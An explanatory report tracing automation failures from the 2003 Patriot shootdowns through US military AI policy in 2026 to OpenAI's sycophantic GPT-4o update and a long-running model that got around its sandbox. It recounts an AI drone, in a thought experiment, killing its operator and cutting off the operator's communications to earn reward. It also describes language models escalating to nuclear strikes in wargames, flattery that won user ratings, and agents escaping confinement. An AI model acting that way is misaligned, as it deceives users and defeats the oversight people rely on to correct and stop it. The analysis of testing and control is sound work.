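An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley, who began working on the system in the late 1970s, that its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard. Safeguard was an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there is much more air traffic. Early studies found its automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use that mode.

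That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. These arrived too fast for a person to direct each step of the response, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army was delighted with the system and kept relying on the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to a base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit the second as it began its descent, killing both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

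The battery had mistaken their aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft also failed to answer the IFF signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery was checking only one of two IFF codes that might have helped, because nobody had loaded the other. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.

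The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because he was timing a later part of the sequence. The inquiry's figure is safer to rely on because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries.

The crew probably only needed to wait for the Tornado's flight path to change, because the computer would then have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them, in the Ministry of Defence's words, to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

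A day later, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, AP reported.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone switched it back to ready.

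On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s near Karbala, back to an aircraft carrier, when Patriot screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile, and that investigators later traced the false signal to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only meant to prepare the launchers, but did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The newest Patriot interceptor uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, it homed in on White's aircraft, and he became the third airman to die.

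The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account, from Central Command. Two batteries and the command post each mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile, and the command post ordered the launch. Their agreement made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". This agreement was weaker evidence than the operators thought, because batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

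*Blue On Blue* (Robert Riggs, 2004) reports that the battalion's data recorders were not working, so the exact sequence may never be known. Unnamed Army sources told Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war, that the missiles launched before anyone could open the display showing the target's speed. The screens at a battery about 100 miles to the south then began showing the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The officers there had more time. They checked the flight data and held their fire, despite an order to launch.

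An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this a clear case of hindsight bias. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

### What the Army already knew

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's computer could misclassify the objects it tracked. Hawley found that software upgrades had not fully solved the problem and that operator training and written procedures did not cover it. While developers looked for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence, they assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

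When operators struggled in tests, evaluators tended to call it a training problem for somebody to fix later, and mostly nobody did. The Army's procedures made this easy. The programme manager has to produce a plan for correcting any equipment fault found in a test before the equipment can go to units. Evaluators can report training faults to the commands responsible, but cannot require a reply.

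*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, places the cause earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers can't comment until changing the design would cost too much. Hawley told the article's author about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel and sent it to the troops anyway. This explanation fits Hawley's, since he also complains that test results arrive too late to matter.

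In 1992 Hawley warned the people developing Patriot and its training that the automatic mode needed more caution. He "got nowhere", so he wrote a paper applying existing research on automation to air defence. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. This is hard for an outsider to check, because the paper wasn't published until 2005 and Hawley himself reported the investigator's remark.

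The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the IFF system's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because it had done badly in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs says that a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles on its screens before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. Riggs saw the same problem in a command post in Kuwait, where soldiers were watching an apparent missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. An officer who was writing daily reports about the false tracks said the reports went to higher command.

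The Army's failure belongs mostly under "not acted on", because the warnings did not change what crews learned or how they operated the system. There was also some dismissal, since the developers showed little urgency about errors they knew of. "Not imagined" is a poor description, given how many warnings there were. "Accepted" does not fit well either, because many users believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so they could not have knowingly taken that risk.

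Hawley reviewed about twenty years of assessments by specialists in his own field, whose job was to examine how soldiers and equipment work together. He found that the specialists never discussed whether operators could still control Patriot effectively or needed a different kind of training. The test results showed the computer's errors and some of the operators' difficulties, but the official assessments did not connect the two.

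### Trusting the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for help with a problem he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the work that followed, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this kind of vigilance from anybody.

Automation turns an operator into a monitor. A soldier who watches a computer direct engagements has less to do from moment to moment, and slowly loses the familiarity with the airspace and the system's behavior that directing every engagement would maintain. The soldier must still take over within seconds when something unusual happens. Hawley argues that automation therefore often increases the need for training, contrary to what many people expect, because the operator must understand how the computer reaches its decisions well enough to know when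 they are wrong.

After the Gulf War the Army gave Patriot operators less training and put less experienced crews in charge. Its own board of inquiry criticised the training that remained for emphasising "rote drills", and also criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". A crew that can only carry out drills will do what the computer recommends, so a system with a human operator can be fully automatic in practice.

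This kind of trust grew gradually as, by Hawley's account, the Army added a little automation at a time over 25 years without ever deciding that soldiers should stop making the decisions. NASA's experience with the O-rings was similar in that respect. Hawley also counts the shootdowns among what Perrow called normal accidents, but with the important qualification that specialists, though bad at predicting when or how often such errors will happen, are very good at predicting what kind they will be.

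According to Riggs's sources, the day after White's death, the screens of the battery that had fired showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had the authority to shoot but did not, because their commanders no longer trusted the system.

### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* says that Patriot batteries destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged, which "undoubtedly saved many lives". The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, but still called the missile defence "a substantial success".

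Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual missions, while about 60 Patriot units monitored the airspace. The Defense Science Board estimated that this gave the units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could lead to a shootdown. The two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties.

Hawley prefers the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, which was two of eleven, or 18%, for American Patriot units. Both figures are correct. With over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a system that rarely mistook a friend for an enemy could still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fired. The first figure matters to a pilot wondering how dangerous Patriot is, but an operator who saw a missile symbol on the screen needed Hawley's, and should have been far more suspicious of the symbol than the Army's training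 allowed.

Waiting to fire was also dangerous. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and in 1991 a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, so the army had good reason to fire early. *Machine Failing* recounts that a timing error built up when the computer ran for too long. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it.

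This is a fair defence of having Patriot in Iraq and of using automatic mode against a heavy missile attack, but it does not justify using nearly the same settings against nine missiles scattered among thousands of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board praised the results but still recommended giving operators more control.

### After the shootdowns

The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot units in the field, reacted to White's death by forbidding them to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, there were no more missiles for it to stop. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

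The Army gave battalion command posts satellite radios and improved the software that classifies targets. It also added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators have to consent to each engagement, so they no longer need the standby arrangement that failed on 2 April. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

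The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the equipment could fail.

Training changed less than equipment did. Hawley's team ran a successful trial of a course built around difficult cases and expert coaching. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team considered more important. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews again made the kinds of mistakes that had led to the deaths in Iraq. According to Hawley, those mistakes were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

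By 2017 training courses were still not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still appeared in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley also distrusted the long-standing requirement for "positive human control" over such weapons, which resembles a rule in the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and in his experience officials said a system met it if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

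The Navy had a similar accident with a different weapon in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Navy investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, as Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos*.

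## AI in the US military from the rogue-drone story to the 2026 strategy

Few people outside the Army heard John Hawley's warnings about Patriot. In 2023, an Air Force colonel's story about a much stranger failure spread online within days, although the test it described never took place.

### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the rogue-drone story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The Society published an account by Robinson and Bridgewater, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, a simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone had learned in training that destroying a site was the preferred result. When the operator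 refused permission for some strikes, it killed the operator.

The story illustrates a known weakness of *reinforcement learning*, a method in which software tries actions, receives points for good results and gradually learns to do whatever earns the most points. If a drone earns points for each site it destroys and none for obeying orders, it misses out on points whenever its operator refuses a strike, and it can earn more if nobody is there to refuse. In Hamilton's story, the trainers respond by deducting points for killing the operator, and the drone then destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

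The Air Force denied on 1 June that it had run such a test, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. The next day the Society added a correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces. Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to realise that "this is a plausible outcome".

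The public took the story to be about a danger no one had foreseen, while an officer responsible for testing the Air Force's AI thought the danger was predictable. But he was only partly right that the experiment was unnecessary. Reasoning can show that a drone might attack its operator, but the Air Force would need tests to learn how often that happens, what kind of training causes it, and whether a penalty stops the attacks or redirects them to the communication tower.

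### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. They apply to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to some less independent ones. The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make "unintended engagements", such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, less likely and less harmful.

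The directive requires testing, and operators must be able to step in if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to the defense secretary about the policy, adds that it confines weapons to a set area and lets people stop an attack. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Scharre (2023), a former Pentagon official who annotated the new text, notes that it also set up a working group to advise on which weapons need approval.

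The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which nobody has clearly defined. Hawley likewise complained that "positive human control" was not clearly defined. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that phrase never appears in department policy.

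Many weapons can avoid the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the exemptions, which include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, a description that roughly fits Patriot. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and cited a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon when reporters asked that year, so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped one.

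Another gap concerns software that recommends targets to a person. Because the person gives the order, the weapon may not count as autonomous, even if the person has only seconds to review the recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The rules described here come from the 2023 version, which the update was due to replace by early September. Gallego asked what would protect service members and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also asked about software that recommends targets.

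### The January 2026 strategy

By then the Pentagon, which had adopted the name Department of War, had announced that it wanted to move faster. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

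AI researchers use *alignment* to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth probably means this too, but he doesn't define the word, and officials also use it to mean agreement between offices.

The memo starts seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry is to improve simulations. Its name presumably comes from *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys an alien species while believing he is playing a training simulation. A third project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models.

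The military is to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth also wants models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and contracts that allow "any lawful use". *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump's June order went further and barred companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. A commander has good reason not to want a contractor to switch off a system in the middle of an operation, but the developer may be the first to learn that its model has a dangerous fault.

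Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. He wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the board could presumably waive parts of it, because the directive is department policy, not a statute.

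In the memo, Hegseth orders measurements of how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. He also asks for a benchmark of "model objectivity", by which he means freedom from ideological tuning. He does not ask for a measure of how often a system makes mistakes.

### For and against moving fast

Hegseth mainly argues that rivals are also building AI into their forces, so a department that is slow to do the same could lose a war. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, thinks the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. Hegseth also says that new models are more robust than old ones. If so, a military that takes years to approve a model ends up with a less reliable one.

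The case is strongest on feedback, where the memo calls for operators to try systems early and developers to hear from them "within days not years". This would have helped with Patriot's oversensitive control panel, which soldiers saw too late for it to be changed.

But early trials work best when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. An office worker can spot a bad summary and report it. If a system recommends the wrong target, the operator may not be able to tell, and the mistake may kill people before anyone reports it.

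The case for racing also depends on hurried systems being useful in a war. An unreliable weapon can deprive an army of the advantage it was supposed to bring, as happened in 2003 when the Air Force restricted Patriot. According to the memo, the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI, which suggests that it has at least some time for tests. That lead may not last long, but the memo gives no estimate of how long it will last or how much time testing would take.

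A deeper problem is that Hegseth declares the risk of imperfect alignment the smaller of two risks, yet treats testing, the department's main way of measuring that risk, as an obstacle.

### The testing office and Congress

DOT&E, the independent testing office that also assesses missile defence, had lost much of its capacity before the memo appeared. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

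In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress had told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April of that year. The committee's job is to consider AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including how people would keep control of them. Its report to Congress is due in January 2027, a year after Hegseth's strategy.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next year's act that would write the directive's review process into law, beyond the authority of the Barrier Removal Board. Weapons would need a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A shared repository might have helped in 2003, when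 warnings about Patriot's false missile detections did not reach every unit.

The same draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would make DOT&E responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions, a large new job for an office facing a two-thirds budget cut. The Arms Control Association notes that the House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Which of these rules become law depends on the compromise text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December.

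Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials set deadlines for the new command exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

A month after Hegseth's memo, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a test of how commercial models behave in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

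On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to the side whose action it had replaced.

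At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side at least threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. Some models escalated further than others.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached a strategic threat or beyond | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
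|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by raising GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing.

The rules help to explain this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The game therefore rewarded escalation, much as the drone in Hamilton's story was rewarded for destroying missile sites. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks. But the rules did not force the result. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon.

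The wargaming specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models, not about people. The escalation did not surprise them, because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom get into the training data.

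Planners cannot use the 95% figure to estimate the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear. It is also a poor estimate of the danger from AI advisers, because Payne's models made the decisions themselves, with no human leader to overrule them. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He worries more about models that advise human strategists, which militaries already use. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during its January raid to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Claude's developer, Anthropic.

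For testers, Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in games with deadlines. It was cautious in games without them and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. A tester who had seen only games without deadlines would have called it restrained and might have recommended it for a command post, where time is usually short.

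This result is tentative. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and plot, and 21 games are too few for firm statistics. As he expected, newer models have since replaced the three he tested. But a department that wants each new model in use within 30 days has to repeat this kind of test quickly for each one, with and without deadlines.

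### How far the Pentagon has accepted the risk

The planners in *Colossus* had not thought about what their computer might do, but the Pentagon has had warnings about military AI. Hamilton described a drone turning on its operator, and Payne cites two studies from 2024 that found language models prone to escalate in military scenarios. One found the models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

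Hegseth's memo therefore belongs mostly under "accepted". Perrow observed that institutions seldom admit to taking a calculated risk, so the memo is unusually open. This classification is somewhat uncertain because "alignment" may mean agreement between offices. In that case, Hegseth is accepting poor coordination, and the memo never mentions the risk of unreliable models.

Even on the more natural reading of the memo, Hegseth accepted a whole category of risks without listing the failure modes or estimating how likely any of them was. A manufacturer that knowingly sells a water tank with a cheap valve, by contrast, has accepted a particular risk. There may be failure modes that nobody in the department has imagined, and it now has fewer independent testers to look for them.

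## Two OpenAI models whose tests missed the problem

A military that adopts new commercial models within 30 days of their release has to rely largely on the developers' own tests. OpenAI has described two occasions when its tests missed a problem. In April 2025 it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, although some testers had been uneasy about the update. In 2026 it gave some staff a research model that could work alone for hours or days, and the model behaved in ways that tests built for shorter tasks had not shown.

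### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, the method behind Hamilton's story of the rogue drone. The points come from reward signals that reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery.

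OpenAI's engineers had also changed how the model used memory and given it fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Perrow found the same kind of unexpected combination at Three Mile Island, but OpenAI could have caught this one because it tested the combined model before launch.

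### The launch checks

The first check was a set of automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good, even on the tests of behaviour.

Expert testers also talked to the model, in what staff call a "vibe check". These testers know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

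The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide or health. OpenAI reports no warning from these tests. It also had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation.

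None of the launch checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not included their work in the launch process. The company therefore had to weigh good scores against a feeling that something was off. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

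The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had given too much weight in training to what users liked, and the test measured the same thing. A model that had learned to please people would naturally do well on it. The Patriot operators made a similar mistake in 2003, when they were reassured that batteries running the same software agreed with each other. The expert testers were a more independent check, and Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers' judgment.

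Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never used the word in a formal test report. The employees spoke after the update had failed, so hindsight may have led them to remember the warning as clearer than it was. But Slack messages are dated, and if they match what the employees remember, "slightly off" greatly understates the warning.

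### Release, withdrawal and promises

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

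The previous version, released on 27 March, was sycophantic too. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported complaints about it on 22 April, two days before the new release began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. For the March version, at least, OpenAI knew about the problem and accepted it for a time because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

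The April episode belongs mainly under "not acted on", because the danger was well known. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival company, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. After the rollback, VentureBeat reported that a developer, Tim Duffy, had already made a public test, so building one was evidently not very hard.

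A test might not have been conclusive, though. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests", but also wondered what such tests would have shown. He had warned in Fortune (2025) that a model trained not to flatter people might learn only to avoid obvious flattery.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Volunteers would test some models before launch and give feedback. The company would improve its automated tests and A/B tests, check models more thoroughly against the Model Spec, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

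The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped a release in September 2026, which is some evidence that safety concerns can now stop one. But the commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. That October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures that had outweighed the testers' unease in April.

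### A model that kept trying

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods and gave a limited group of staff monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes got around restrictions, including those of its sandbox, to pursue its task.

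Earlier models usually stopped at such a restriction and went back to the user. This model often kept trying to get past it, in one case for an hour before it succeeded. A tester who ended that run after ten minutes would have recorded that the model had stayed within its limits.

Even rare behaviour becomes likely in a long enough run. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something unwanted at each step would do it at least once in about 2% of 20-step tests, but in about 86% of 2,000-step runs. The real chance probably isn't constant and may well rise during a run, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs.

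Many safeguards for AI assistants check one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something its user would not have approved.

OpenAI paused staff access and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in actual use. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole run. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

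OpenAI checked the repairs by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI published no counts and rated the severity itself, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay. Tests made from past failures are also better at catching repeats than at finding new failures. Later that year, a similar cycle of pausing and repairing failed in a related area. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that security upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach were insufficient and that agents escaped a sandbox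 again in September.

OpenAI called the long-running model's failures "novel", but the general danger was not new, since people had argued for years about whether an AI could escape confinement. Still, OpenAI's tests had not captured the behaviour, so this case is closer to "not imagined" than the GPT-4o case is. With GPT-4o, the company could have delayed the April 2025 launch and asked its testers what was bothering them. OpenAI describes no such warning about the long-running model before staff began using it, and taking testers more seriously would not have helped if their tests ended too soon.

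### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", because test conditions never perfectly match real use. A company should therefore release a model to a few users first, watch closely, and be ready to pause or withdraw it. The company can use what it learns in its next tests. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had similarly written that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems.

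It is surely true that testers have to decide what to look for before they have seen how people will use a model, just as the makers of a water tank have to list its failure modes before they sell it. But OpenAI already knew about sycophancy and could have tested for it, so this does not excuse the missing test.

The GPT-4o update also had a form of gradual release. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and the results made the company more confident in a faulty model. Releasing a model to a few people first is useful only if the company is looking for the right problems.

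OpenAI was not yet looking for some of the most serious problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Public mockery led OpenAI to withdraw the April update within days, but some people's harmful conversations with other versions of ChatGPT went on for weeks or months. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was available too briefly to explain most of these crises, and nobody knows how many of these people would have had one anyway.

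These cases strengthen the objection that gradual release makes users part of the test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million. At that scale, a fault that seriously harms one user in a million would harm 500 people. The company learns from harm to its users, and some of what it learns may not be new. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". When she tested the company's technology around 2020, it sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

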